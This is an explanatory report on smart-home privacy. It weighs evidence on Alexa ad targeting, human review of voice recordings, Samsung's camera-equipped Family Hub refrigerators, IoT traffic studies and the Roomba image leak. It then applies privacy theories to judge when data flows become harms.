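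Researchers set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an invented interest such as fashion, dating or connected cars. For each interest, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and used a synthetic voice to speak the sample commands. A tenth account, the control, had an Echo but used no skills. They then visited the same websites from all ten accounts at the same time and recorded the advertisements and advertisers' bids to show them.

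The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account. After the fashion account had used its skills, Amazon listed its interests as including "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care". The smart home account's interests included "Home & Kitchen". This is the most direct evidence in the study because it comes from Amazon's own records, but it is limited. Amazon returned inferred interests for only three of the nine accounts, and some fitted poorly. For example, Amazon listed electronics and DIY tools as interests of the health and fitness account.

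The bids provide broader but less direct evidence. When the researchers had installed the skills but not yet used them, bids for the nine accounts did not differ significantly from those for the control. After use, the median bids were about two to five times the control's, and the difference was statistically significant for six accounts. This change makes it less likely that the control account simply happened to attract low bids. But the experiment had only one control and one account for each interest, so it cannot show how much bids vary between accounts used in the same way.

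The study's best-known figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average bid. Across all bids, those for the health and fitness account did not differ significantly from the control's.

The evidence that Amazon passed the data on to other companies is weak. Advertisers often match the identifiers they use for the same browser, a practice called cookie syncing. The researchers saw 41 advertisers send their identifiers to Amazon, but did not see Amazon send its own to them. The technology site 9to5Mac overstated this finding when it described Amazon and third parties as sharing voice interactions with up to 41 advertising partners. The 41 companies bid more on average than others for most of the accounts, but they also did so for the control, which had no voice requests to share.

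The speakers' own traffic showed little contact with outside companies. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and only 31 contacted third parties, some of which provided advertising or tracking services. Amazon handles nearly all communication between an Echo and its skills, so someone monitoring traffic in the home sees less of what happens to the data than they would with a television.

Amazon said that the study relied on "inaccurate inferences or speculation", and that it does not sell customers' personal information. However, according to Axios' *Lawsuit claims Amazon using Alexa to target ads at customers* (2022), an Amazon spokesperson also said that a record of a customer ordering paper towels or playing a song through Alexa could inform advertisements. After the study's release, Amazon updated its Alexa help pages to state that it uses interactions with Alexa to target advertisements.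 According to the current FAQs, someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels might see advertisements for cleaning products.

The main finding, that Amazon uses people's Alexa requests to choose advertisements, is therefore no longer in dispute. But Iqbal and colleagues, who studied records of which skills someone used, say that Amazon did not use voice recordings directly for this purpose. Owners can turn off Amazon's interest-based advertisements on Alexa. They can also tell skill developers not to use their advertising identifiers for targeting, but Amazon leaves it to the developers to comply.

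### People who listen to recordings

In the summer of 2019, news reports revealed that employees and contractors of several makers listened to recordings from voice assistants. They transcribed the recordings and labeled mistakes so that engineers could improve the software. Some recordings contained private and intimate moments. The reports caused an outcry, and Schönherr and colleagues say that many companies paused the work.

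Human review stopped only temporarily. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says that people review an "extremely small sample" of interactions, without giving a number. A reviewer might notice that Alexa heard "Boston" when someone had asked about Austin. Owners can change whether Amazon uses their voice recordings to improve its services, but someone who doesn't know that people listen has little reason to look for the setting.

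### Amazon's 2025 change

For a few years, some Echo owners could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process speech itself instead of sending recordings to Amazon. Amazon withdrew the setting on March 28, 2025. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reports that the company had emailed affected owners two weeks earlier, apparently only those who had turned the setting on.

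The change affected fewer people than many headlines suggested. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* points out that only three Echo models ever offered the option, and only in the US and in English. Other owners had always had to send recordings to use the assistant. Amazon said it was concentrating on the privacy controls that customers use most and that work well with generative AI, which relies on Amazon's servers.

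This explains why a request has to reach a server, but not why the recording does. The speaker could turn speech into text and send only the text for a large model on the server to answer. Iqbal and colleagues had already proposed a similar arrangement, in which software outside Amazon's control would do the transcription, and said that no functionality would be lost. That is probably too optimistic, because a small model on a speaker is likely to make more mistakes and the server cannot identify the voice from text alone. Some owners would probably accept these disadvantages, but they have not had the choice since March 2025.

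The closest remaining option is not to save recordings. With this setting, Amazon receives each recording but deletes it after processing the request. The table shows owners' current options.

| Owner's choice | Recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic deletion | Amazon keeps it until the owner deletes it | Amazon keeps it until the owner deletes it |
| Automatic deletion | Amazon deletes it after 3 or 18 months | Amazon deletes it after 3 or 18 months |
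| Do not save recordings | Amazon deletes it after processing | Amazon deletes it after 30 days |
| Microphone button off | The speaker makes none | The speaker makes none |

Retention periods for transcripts start from the last request in a conversation, so a long conversation can extend them. Choosing not to save recordings also disables voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking.

Even after a recording is deleted, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did, which products someone searched for and what it has learned about their preferences. If an owner has reported a problem with an answer, Amazon also keeps a copy of the related transcript. It continues to use models it has trained on the deleted recording. Amazon revised Alexa's privacy settings after a $25 million penalty in the US over children's recordings, according to The Independent.

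Some Echo models can still handle a few requests without the internet, such as turning on a light, but the speaker sends Amazon the recording once it is online again.

### Assistants based on language models

Amazon and Google are replacing their older assistants with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which are based on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. A model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 3 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That is 1,500 times the size of the Echo's 2-megabyte detector, so the conversation takes place on a server.

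Alexa+ also changes when the speaker records. When someone joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on their compatible Echo devices so they can continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake other speech for a follow-up request, for example when someone asks a question and then talks to another person in the room. Some Echo Show devices, which have a screen and a camera, also let people interrupt Alexa without the wake word if they are facing the screen. An indicator shows when the device is recording.

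The 2020 experiments do not cover this kind of mistake, because they tested speakers that were waiting for a wake word. Follow Up Mode probably produces most of its unintended recordings just after real requests, when people are at home and talking. Owners can turn the mode off, but it stays on if they leave Alexa+ without doing so.

More of what people say may also reach other companies. In 2018, Amazon emphasised that it shared only limited information with skills. With Alexa+, it may add relevant information from earlier interactions. In Amazon's own example, someone asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa sends the skill information from previous conversations about snorkelling gear and beach destinations. This could improve the playlist, but few people would expect a music service to receive that information.

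Owners of the older Alexa who had enabled the feature could delete recordings by saying "Delete what I just said". Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* says this does not work with Alexa+, so owners have to use the app or website.

Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* describes a setting called Home History. If it is on and the household uses Voice Match, which recognises voices, Google saves requests in the owner's account for 18 months by default. Google also uses these requests to develop its services, including by training generative AI models. Owners can delete saved requests, change how long Google keeps them or turn Home History off.

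Televisions are getting similar assistants. LG added Microsoft's Copilot to the home screens of its sets in late 2025, at first without a way to delete the icon. LG described it as a shortcut that opens Copilot in the television's browser, so users' questions go to Microsoft's servers. People often speak to a television's assistant by holding down a button on the remote, which avoids wake-word mistakes unless the set also listens for a wake word.

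Different privacy settings can also apply when someone makes the same request through a television. Amazon's setting for interest-based advertisements on Alexa does not apply to advertisements on Fire TV, even when someone uses Alexa to control it. An owner who has turned off personalised advertising on a kitchen speaker may therefore still get personalised advertisements on Fire TV after asking Alexa for a film.

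## What refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and other appliances report

Household appliances collect information that televisions and speakers mostly do not, such as what a family eats, when it does laundry and how large its rooms are. Researchers have measured this data much less than data from those devices. Two of the largest laboratory studies that include appliances date from 2019 and 2023, before several of the AI features now on sale existed.

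### Sensors and usage logs

An oven needs a thermometer and a washing machine needs a water-level sensor whether or not they are online. An internet connection lets the maker collect the readings, and AI features use them to adjust the machine. *Samsung targets Latin America with Family Hub and AI Combo* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an air conditioner that learns its owner's habits and sets the temperature to suit them. SmartThings, Samsung's system for connecting household devices, also learns a household's routines so it can run several appliances together.

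The log of a connected washing machine might contain the programme, the temperature, the start and finish times and any error codes. According to Kwon's *Samsung's AI appliance subscriptions near 1 trillion won* (2026), Samsung warns Korean subscribers when its AI detects signs of a fault. These warnings probably depend on such records. Someone could also use the records to work out when people are usually at home and when they go on holiday. The EU's Data Act gives owners certain rights to these records.

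### A refrigerator that recognises food

Samsung's Family Hub refrigerators have a touchscreen on the door and a camera inside. In the 2026 models, the camera sits at the top and points down at the food going in and out (SamMobile, 2026). Software uses the pictures to list what the refrigerator contains and where each item is. According to Samsung's *Sustainability in Our Products > Home Appliances*, the refrigerator also uses the list to recommend recipes.

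Earlier versions of Samsung's smart fridge recognised 37 kinds of fresh food and up to 50 packaged products by comparing pictures with a database on the device. A Samsung executive says in Tom's Guide's *'2026 could be a tipping point' for the smart kitchen* that the new version, built with Google's Gemini model, uses data stored in the cloud instead. SoyaCincau's *Samsung’s Smart Fridge Now Reads Food Labels With Cloud AI* (2026) reports that the new version reads labels and tracks eating habits.

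A server can read a label only if it receives a legible image, so the new version very probably uploads pictures or parts of them. The use of Gemini does not settle whether those pictures go to Samsung, Google or both. The camera may also photograph hands, and a legible label could identify medicine such as insulin as well as food.

The new recognition software also reached refrigerators that people already owned. Samsung (2026) began sending it to US models with 32-inch screens on May 11, and SamMobile (2026) reported that models with 9-inch screens would get it later in the year. A refrigerator that recognised food on the device when it was bought could therefore come to rely on a server. In September, Samsung extended the Tizen 10 operating system to more refrigerators, washers and dryers, according to *Samsung expands Tizen 10 update to more home appliances* (Shaik, 2026). Samsung guarantees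 updates for up to seven years on the Family Hub, so what a buyer learns in the shop may soon be out of date.

A tester could check part of this by measuring the amount of traffic, as with television fingerprints. An entry such as "milk, top shelf" takes a few dozen bytes, so a large upload whenever someone put food away would suggest that the refrigerator was sending pictures.

### Advertisements on the refrigerator door

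In September 2025, Samsung began a pilot that showed advertisements on some Family Hub refrigerators in the US. PPC Land reports that these models cost $1,800 to $3,500, and that the software update that added the advertisements also brought new terms of service and a new privacy notice. The advertisements appeared when the door screen was idle, but not when it was displaying art or photo albums. Owners could dismiss an advertisement for the rest of its campaign, according to Fortune (2025).

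Tom's Guide's *Samsung's smart fridge will start showing ads* describes complaints on Reddit from owners who had not expected ads on an appliance they had already paid for. Samsung later released a widget that combines ads with news, calendar events and weather. TechRadar's *Samsung launches ads on its smart fridges* notes that owners can turn the ads off in the refrigerator's settings.

Samsung says the advertisements are "contextual or non-personal" and the refrigerators "are not collecting personal information or tracking consumers", according to *Here's what ads on your $2,000 Samsung smart fridge will look like*. A contextual advertisement depends on where and when it appears, not on who sees it, so it needs no data about the household.

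The second part of the statement is hard to take literally, because a list of someone's food is personal information if Samsung can link it to their account. The company probably means that it does not collect such information for advertising. Samsung could also arguably describe an advertisement for pasta sauce as "contextual" if it showed the advertisement because the camera detected pasta, though there is no evidence that it does this.

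Samsung has a system for personalised advertising on other devices. Samsung's *Tech for All > Privacy* says that targeted advertisements use a resettable identifier and that the company asks for consent first. Samsung could therefore personalise advertisements on a connected appliance, but this doesn't show that it does so on refrigerators. Researchers could test whether it does by filling identical refrigerators with different food and comparing the advertisements, much as they tested whether Alexa requests affect advertising.

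The pilot shows that even expensive appliances can carry advertising. Roku uses its platform revenue to offset its losses on hardware, but Samsung put advertisements on appliances that cost at least $1,800.

### What laboratory measurements found

*Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (Ren, Dubois and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of 81 connected devices, 46 in a US laboratory and 35 in a British one. The devices included a Samsung refrigerator, washer and dryer. In 34,586 controlled experiments, the researchers recorded the devices' traffic while switching them on, operating them and leaving them alone overnight. For six months, 36 participants also used the US laboratory like a studio apartment, storing food in the refrigerator and washing their clothes.

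Of the 81 devices, 72 contacted at least one company other than the maker. Most of these companies provided hosting. The US devices contacted 98 destinations that belonged to hosting and delivery services, and seven that belonged to others, such as Netflix and tracking companies. Amazon's servers received traffic from 31 of the 46 US devices. Ren and colleagues point out that a hosting company that receives traffic from so many devices could learn which ones a household has and when people use them, even if it cannot read the data.

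In the UK, 83.8% of devices contacted servers outside their region, compared with 56% in the US, and most of the UK laboratory's traffic went to the US.

To measure encryption, the researchers first looked for standard encrypted protocols. For the remaining traffic, they calculated how random the bytes looked, because encrypted data, unlike ordinary text, resembles random noise. They classified ambiguous traffic as undetermined. The table shows the average shares for devices in the US laboratory.

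| Kind of device | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Undetermined | Third parties, excluding hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 26.9% | 7.1% | 63.3% | 1 |
| Televisions and streaming devices | 61.2% | 8.0% | 30.7% | 4 |
| Smart speakers | 61.2% | 1.4% | 36.0% | 0 |

The researchers could not classify most of the appliances' traffic. Many appliances used the makers' own protocols, which were often only partly encrypted. More than a quarter of the data from the Samsung washer and dryer was unencrypted. The refrigerator sent its MAC address, a permanent number that identifies its network hardware, without encryption, so an internet provider could have used it to track the device. The researchers found few other personal details in the readable traffic from any device. Much of that traffic was software updates and commands, such as those to turn something on.

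The researchers also trained software to recognise activities from traffic patterns and applied it to 28 hours of traffic recorded in the US laboratory while nobody was there. The software matched the refrigerator's traffic to a voice command six times and to someone viewing the inside three times. The researchers could not explain these matches and warned that the software could be wrong, so the matches are not good evidence of secret recording.

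One refrigerator, one washer and one dryer, all from the same maker, are weak evidence about appliances in general. The 2019 study by Ren and colleagues did not test opt-outs on the refrigerator or washer, and it did not decrypt any traffic, because early attempts mostly failed and often made devices malfunction. The evidence for televisions and speakers is stronger, because researchers have tested opt-outs on televisions and decrypted an Echo's traffic.

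A newer study, *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025), examined 77 devices from 38 brands in China and found better encryption. Unencrypted traffic peaked at 10%, although some devices still used outdated encryption. Only 0.25% of all traffic went abroad. Most devices relied on large companies such as Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent, which could observe devices from many brands, as Amazon could in 2019. Because the two studies tested different devices in different countries, they cannot show how much makers have improved.

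Software updates make old results less reliable too. *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), a survey of the research, warns that an update can change what a device does. For example, no test from before 2026, including the 2019 one, can show what the Samsung refrigerator's Gemini-based recognition sends.

### What devices reveal to each other and to phone apps

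Devices also exchange data within the home. A phone has to find a speaker before playing music through it, so many devices announce themselves to everything on the Wi-Fi. *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied this local traffic among 93 devices in a laboratory and tested 2,335 Android apps with them. It also analysed data that volunteers collected in about 3,800 homes.

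Many devices announced their model or a permanent identifier. Some sent a name the owner had chosen, which could include a person's name and the room. Amazon's Echo speakers searched the whole network every day, and an LG television also sent search requests. A GE microwave oven put random characters in its network name, which shows that makers can avoid some of this exposure.

These announcements could help a company recognise a household. In 2,814 of the homes, devices revealed one common type of identifier, the UUID, which was enough to single out 94% of those homes from the others. But the volunteers typically recorded less than an hour of traffic, so the study does not show whether the identifiers stay the same for months.

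The announcements do not leave the home unless another device or an app passes them on. The companion app for a Blueair air purifier sent the company the purifier's MAC address together with the phone's approximate location and advertising identifier. Like a television's serial number, the MAC address could let the company link a new advertising identifier to the old one after a reset. Someone who examined only the purifier's own traffic would miss this transmission, and Ren and colleagues left app traffic out of their analysis.

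An appliance maker's app may have a reason to ask for more permissions during setup. From Android 9, for example, an app needed location permission to read the name of the Wi-Fi network, so even a simple setup app might ask for it. Once the owner agreed, the app could also locate the phone.

On Android 13, a test app that Girish and colleagues built could discover other devices on the network without asking the user for permission, which iPhones required. About 9% of the apps in the study scanned the network, mostly for legitimate reasons such as finding the device they controlled. Google was discussing possible changes with the researchers, so current phones may behave differently.

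### Maps and images from robot vacuum cleaners

A robot vacuum cleaner can build a floor plan by combining its own movements with laser or camera measurements. It can do this without a server, but showing the plan in an app when the owner is away usually means sending a copy through one.

A robot vacuum's map of a home would be hard to detect in encrypted traffic because it can be very small. If the robot divides a 100-square-metre home into squares 5 centimetres wide, the map has 40,000 squares. Recording only whether each square is free or blocked takes 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, which is far less than a typical photograph and could easily be mistaken for routine telemetry.

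Some robot vacuums also take pictures. iRobot's Roomba J7 uses a front-facing camera to navigate, recognise objects and let owners look around their home, according to Proteus Cyber's *Roomba Says Sensitive Pics Leaked Online*. A robot can recognise a cable without uploading a picture of it, but engineers first have to train the recognition software on many images, preferably from real homes. People usually label the objects in these images by hand.

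This labelling led to a leak of images from test versions of the Roomba. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that iRobot collected images from the homes of employees and recruited testers and shared them with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires people to label data. In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled some of the images and posted at least 15 in social media groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a child. A labeller had covered the woman's face, but nobody had obscured the other people in the images, according to extracts from the original investigation published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

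iRobot replied that the people involved had signed consent agreements and that it had not shared any customer data. Its chief executive said that such images were necessary for training. The company ended its contract with Scale AI, which said that the workers had broken their own agreements.

The testers had agreed that iRobot could use their video for "machine learning and object detection", and iRobot had promised to vet its suppliers. But MIT Technology Review found no mention in the agreements it saw that other people would look at the images. iRobot said that tests involving labelled images had more specific terms, but it declined to share the agreements for the leaked images.

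Nearly a dozen testers contacted the magazine after its first report. One had assumed that someone would watch the video only if there was a fault. Another, who worked in IT for a bank, had understood that people would label it and thought iRobot had explained the collection responsibly, but objected that a contractor had been able to export the images. People who contact a magazine after a leak are not a representative sample, but testers tend to know more about technology than the average buyer, so buyers would probably find such terms at least as hard to understand.

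The test versions recorded video specifically for training, so the leak does not show that a Roomba from a shop uploads pictures in the same way. According to iRobot, more than 95% of its image collection came from employees and recruited volunteers. Most other makers that MIT Technology Review asked also said they did not train on customers' data. Ecovacs called its sources confidential, and Samsung did not say where its data came from. This information comes from the companies' own statements rather than from measurements of what their robots send.

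What happened after the upload is more relevant to ordinary customers. If a company sends their images to outside labellers, a worker could copy those too, even if the robot is secure. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* cites a security review that found no problems with the Roomba i3, but people with authorised access leaked the images. The owner's consent is also not consent from everyone else at home. The privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn told MIT Technology Review that iRobot's arrangement left one tester to consent for the whole household.

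## When a data flow breaks expectations and when it does harm

iRobot told its testers that it would use their video for machine learning, but at least one of them had not imagined that anyone would routinely watch it. Whether such a data flow is unexpected depends on what "expected" means, and whether it is harmful depends on what counts as a privacy harm. Surveys can show what people expect, but they cannot show by themselves that anyone is worse off.

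### Three meanings of "expected"

In a data flow, a sender passes a kind of information about someone to a recipient under certain conditions. Saying that people expect a data flow can mean that they predict it, that they think it should happen, or that the company has told them about it.

A data flow can meet expectations in one of these senses and break them in another. The World (2015), a US radio programme, reported that Samsung had warned customers in its privacy policy that televisions with voice recognition would send what people said, including anything sensitive, to a third party. An owner who had not read the policy could easily have assumed that the words stayed in the television. A more cynical owner might predict that the maker sells everything it collects and still find this unacceptable. Few owners predict that a vacuum cleaner will send crash reports, but most would probably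 accept it.

The premise that devices send data owners do not expect concerns what owners predict their devices will do. Their views on what should happen are a better guide to whether a data flow wrongs them. A company can correct owners' predictions and make their consent meaningful by telling them what a device sends, but only if they notice and understand the explanation.

### Contextual integrity

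The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a data flow respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) explains that the theory describes every flow by five parameters. The table applies these parameters to two examples.

| Parameter | Content recognition on a television | Recording by a smart speaker |
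|---|---|---|
| Subject: whom the information is about | Whoever is using the television | The person asking, and anyone else within earshot |
| Sender | The television | The speaker |
| Recipient | The company that runs the recognition service | The maker of the assistant |
| Type of information | Fingerprints of the picture from a connected laptop | A recorded request for the weather forecast |
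| Condition of transmission | The owner accepted the feature during setup | Someone said the wake word |

Changing any one parameter can break a norm. For example, most people are happy to share their medical records with their doctor in confidence, but would object if the recipient were their boss.

The weather request fits existing norms fairly well, because someone asked a question and the recipient needs the recording to answer it. If the speaker activates by mistake, the condition changes, because nobody asked a question. If an employee listens to the recording, the data has a new recipient. The television example is harder to justify. For decades, televisions received pictures and sent nothing back, so a set that sends information about what is on a laptop's screen is a new kind of sender. If the company then sells advertisers access to households that watch certain programmes, the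 recipient and the condition change too, even though the advertisers may learn less than the company did.

The theory is less certain when a device is so new that no norms exist. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, a scholarly chapter, describes the norms for voice assistants as only just emerging. Norms may also follow practice. AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, quotes a lawyer for an industry body as saying that consumers already have expectations about data collection from mobile apps, and that the industry could apply those expectations to televisions. If people's predictions alone determined whether a practice was acceptable, a company could make any practice acceptable by continuing it until everyone knew about it.

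Nissenbaum judges a new flow by whether it serves the purposes and values of its setting. People relax and talk freely at home, which counts against reporting on them to advertisers. But people can disagree about what a setting is for, so they can use the theory more reliably to identify the question than to answer it.

### What owners predict

For *What Can't Data Be Used For?* (2018), Malkin, Bernd and colleagues surveyed 591 US internet users, 61% of whom owned a smart TV, in November 2016. Each person read about one feature, such as voice recognition or personalised recommendations, and answered questions about its data. Among those who read about one of five features that use viewing history, sound, video or photos, 37% expected any data the television uploaded to be used for other purposes too, 40% did not, and 22% were unsure.

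The answers depended heavily on the type of data. Only 28% expected other uses of photos, but a sizable majority expected other uses of viewing history. People were also more suspicious when the researchers described a specific purpose. For example, 61% thought companies were likely to combine data from the television with data from people's other devices to build a profile of their habits.

The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that owners don't know their viewing data is valuable to companies. But the question was about viewing history used for recommendations. The researchers did not ask whether people expected a TV to analyse the picture from a laptop or games console, which is harder to guess.

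Of the 486 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 35% wrongly believed that strong legal safeguards prevented or limited sharing. Of these, 44% expected no other uses of their data, compared with 31% of the rest.

Awareness may have grown since. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2020), the market research company Hub Entertainment Research found that 71% of US consumers knew that smart TVs can track viewing. People can know this without knowing whether their own set does it or which company receives the data. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, watched 16 volunteers work through television menus and found that people may not understand what their sets collect. *Understanding User Privacy Concerns of Shared Smart TVs* (2025), based on interviews with 22 users, found that people were still unsure about this. Studies this small can show that confusion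 exists, but not how common it is.

The evidence on smart speakers is stronger because it concerns people's own recordings. *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Participants installed a browser extension that retrieved their stored recordings and picked up to five at random. They then answered questions about each one. The researchers never had access to the recordings.

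At the time, both companies kept recordings indefinitely unless the owner deleted them. Only 48.3% of owners knew this. Another 41.4% thought the companies kept them temporarily, 4.3% thought the companies did not keep them, and 6.0% were unsure. More than half did not know they could play their past recordings.

More than 10% of the recordings were unintentional. Some contained only noise or the television, and in others the speaker was not talking to the device. The true proportion is probably higher, because the researchers had already removed recordings that the assistant had recognised as mistakes. The misactivations found in laboratories therefore also happen in homes, and companies stored some of the resulting recordings as real requests.

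The sample was small, and people who dislike sharing data may have refused to install the extension. Even so, about half of the participants, who used these devices regularly, were wrong or unsure about a basic fact. There is good evidence that storing voice recordings goes against what users expect. For televisions, it depends on the data flow.

### What people accept

What people expect a device to do can differ from what they find acceptable. In the television survey, Malkin and colleagues found that 77% considered it unacceptable for the set's maker to have access to the data, and they objected to other recipients more. Taken literally, this would rule out the many features that need to send data to the maker's server to work. But some respondents may have understood "access" to mean that employees would look at the data.

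Speaker owners were more relaxed about actual recordings. Malkin and colleagues report that for 74.0% of recordings, owners accepted their use to improve the assistant. But for 48.7% of recordings, they found it unacceptable for the maker to use them for its own promotional offers, and for 64.6%, to use them for other companies' offers. They were also about twice as likely to object to review by a person as by a computer.

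Apthorpe and colleagues tested many more combinations. They kept the device's owner as the subject and varied the other four parameters of contextual integrity to produce 3,840 descriptions, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's eating habits to its manufacturer if the owner is notified. 1,731 US adults each rated 82 descriptions from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), so each description received about 37 ratings on average.

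Only flows with the owner's consent had positive average scores for every recipient, from 0.58 to 1.38. Flows for advertising scored between −1.51 and −1.24, lower than the same flows with no stated condition. Telling people that the privacy policy permitted a flow improved its score but usually left it negative. The devices did not include televisions, and respondents decided for themselves what "consent" meant. They may have imagined something quite different from accepting a long agreement to make a new television work.

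A newer study suggests that people care a great deal about how far their data travels. In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 412 users of voice assistants in China and interviewed 40 of them. Perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home network, and again when it passed from the service provider to third parties. This held for different types of data and groups of users. Promises to anonymise the data did little to reassure users, especially when third parties would receive it, because users doubted that companies would keep those promises.

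These results agree on advertising and third parties, even though the studies cover different devices and two countries. They show that many data flows conflict with what people think should happen. That is a reason for concern, but people can disapprove of something that leaves them no worse off.

### When an unexpected flow becomes a harm

The legal scholar Ryan Calo divides privacy harms into subjective and objective harms. A subjective harm is the discomfort or fear of believing one is under unwanted observation. An objective harm occurs when someone uses information about a person against them, in a way they did not anticipate or could not refuse. Calo compares the two to assault, which in law is the fear of an unwanted blow, and battery, which is the blow itself.

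Both kinds of harm can occur without anyone seeing the data. Someone who wrongly believes that their speaker records everything may stop talking freely in the kitchen, which is a subjective harm even if the device sends nothing. A program that uses someone's data to deny them a service does objective harm even if no employee sees the data. But a secret data flow that nobody uses against the person causes neither kind of harm, at least until they find out. In 1881, a Michigan court allowed a woman to recover damages after she learned that a man present at her child's birth, whom she had taken for a medical assistant, was not one.

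*Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) lists seven types of harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. Autonomy harms matter most for these devices. They include manipulation, failure to inform people, thwarted expectations, lack of control, and chilling effects, in which people avoid saying or doing something because someone may be watching.

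The two theories differ on whether a television does harm if it secretly sends fingerprints and nothing further happens. Under Citron and Solove's typology, the broken expectation can itself be a harm. Calo's division would require distress or an adverse use. If a broken expectation is enough, the premise that some data flows do harm follows almost directly from the premise that owners do not expect them. That would settle the question by definition, so it is worth asking separately whether these flows lead to anything worse than a loss of control.

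Citron and Solove also argue that small harms add up. Suppose that targeted advertisements annoy each of 30 million households for ten seconds a week. Each household loses less than nine minutes a year, but together they lose more than 4 million hours. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to benefits. If better recommendations saved each household twenty seconds a week, the time saved would exceed the time lost, which would favour the companies.

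### Four hard cases

Suppose a television sends a fingerprint to a server, which recognises a football match, adjusts the picture and immediately deletes the fingerprint. Nobody uses the information against the viewer, so there is no objective harm. There is subjective harm only if the viewer finds out and minds. If the maker never mentioned the feature, it might have failed to inform its customers, but it is hard to identify anything else they have lost. However, an owner cannot tell whether the company deletes the fingerprint.

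A household profile sold to advertisers is different because the company uses the information to influence the people it describes. Even then, the harm depends on the use. The same kind of data could be used to advertise football boots to a family of football fans, which does almost no harm, or to advertise online gambling at 3 a.m. to someone who watches poker at that hour every night, which could exploit a weakness. Citron and Solove's category of manipulation would cover the gambling advertisement, and Calo gives a similar example of marketers who trade lists of elderly people. A profile may also be wrong about the household, or reveal one person's interests to everyone else who uses the television, though there is little evidence of how often either causes problems.

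The third case is a recording of a child or guest who never agreed to it. In the smart speaker survey, Malkin and colleagues found that 32.4% of recordings were of someone else in the household and 4.3% were of guests. At least 6.75% were of children. Owners were more protective of these voices than of their own. Among those who wanted to delete at least one recording, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason and 7.7% mentioned a guest. One parent was "kind of shocked" to hear their son.

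*Who Cares?*, a 2025 survey by Frik, Zhan and colleagues, asked 761 people in the US to imagine that they either owned a camera, speaker or door lock or were someone else in the home. The other person was a housemate, a friend staying overnight, an Airbnb guest or a domestic worker. On average, participants found it unacceptable in every scenario to use that person's data for product recommendations. They were more willing to allow its use to keep people safe or investigate a crime.

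Playing the owner made little difference to most answers. Most participants in both roles (68% overall) said makers should not share such data. But 44% of those playing the owner thought the owner could share it, compared with 25% of those playing the other person. The scenarios were imaginary, so the survey is evidence of what people consider acceptable, not of actual harm.

When Amazon stores a child's request for a song, the child suffers no obvious loss. The problem is whether storing it is justified. A parent can consent for a young child, but a speaker's owner cannot do so for an adult guest. Staying in the room is weak evidence of consent, particularly for domestic workers. Frik and colleagues cite earlier research in which these workers were often unwilling to raise privacy concerns with their employers.

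A database that has not leaked can still put users at risk. If the chance of a leak is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%. Keeping data longer therefore increases the risk even if the company's security never gets worse. Leaks can also come from people other than hackers, as the iRobot leak showed.

Citron and Solove criticize courts for often refusing to treat such a risk as a harm. People would pay to avoid a serious risk, which suggests that it makes them worse off, and worrying about it is unpleasant even if no leak happens. But if the company deletes the database after ten years without a leak, it is hard to say what a customer who never knew about the risk has lost. The risk is a good reason to limit what companies keep, but it is weaker evidence that they have already harmed anyone.

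### The argument from cheaper devices

Makers can reply that their customers gain more from these data flows than they lose. Income from advertising and data lets companies sell devices for less. Roku lost money on hardware in 2025, and at that rate it would have had to charge about $342 for a $300 television just to cover its direct costs. The discount matters most to people with little money, who might not be able to afford a television at the higher price.

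Many owners also seem content with the arrangement. Malkin and colleagues found that 71.7% of speaker owners had never had a privacy concern about their device. When they heard their own recordings, 55.2% did not want to delete any. Most of the recordings were mundane, and some owners wanted the company to keep theirs because they thought this helped the assistant understand them.

And an advertising profile may cause no measurable loss. The household will see advertisements anyway, and some people may prefer relevant ones. In 1995, an Illinois court found that American Express had not deprived its cardholders of anything of value by profiling their spending for marketing. If all this is right, forcing companies to stop would raise prices to protect people from something most of them do not mind.

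The argument depends on buyers knowing what they are trading. In the smart speaker survey, about half of owners did not know that the companies kept their recordings indefinitely, and for most recordings, owners found use in other companies' advertising unacceptable. *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) interviewed smart home owners and found that they trusted makers to protect their privacy but did not check whether they did. The owners were also unaware of what algorithms can infer from devices without cameras or microphones. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, which reviews research on voice assistants, reports that users expressed few concerns but had an incomplete understanding of the risks.

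Buyers also tend to learn the terms too late to compare prices. When O'Keeffe declined to share viewing data while setting up a Vizio television, the set worked only with devices connected by cable or an aerial. Someone who discovers this after unpacking a television has much less choice than someone who reads about it in the shop. This may explain why the users interviewed in *Understanding User Privacy Concerns of Shared Smart TVs* said they felt forced to accept practices that made them uncomfortable.

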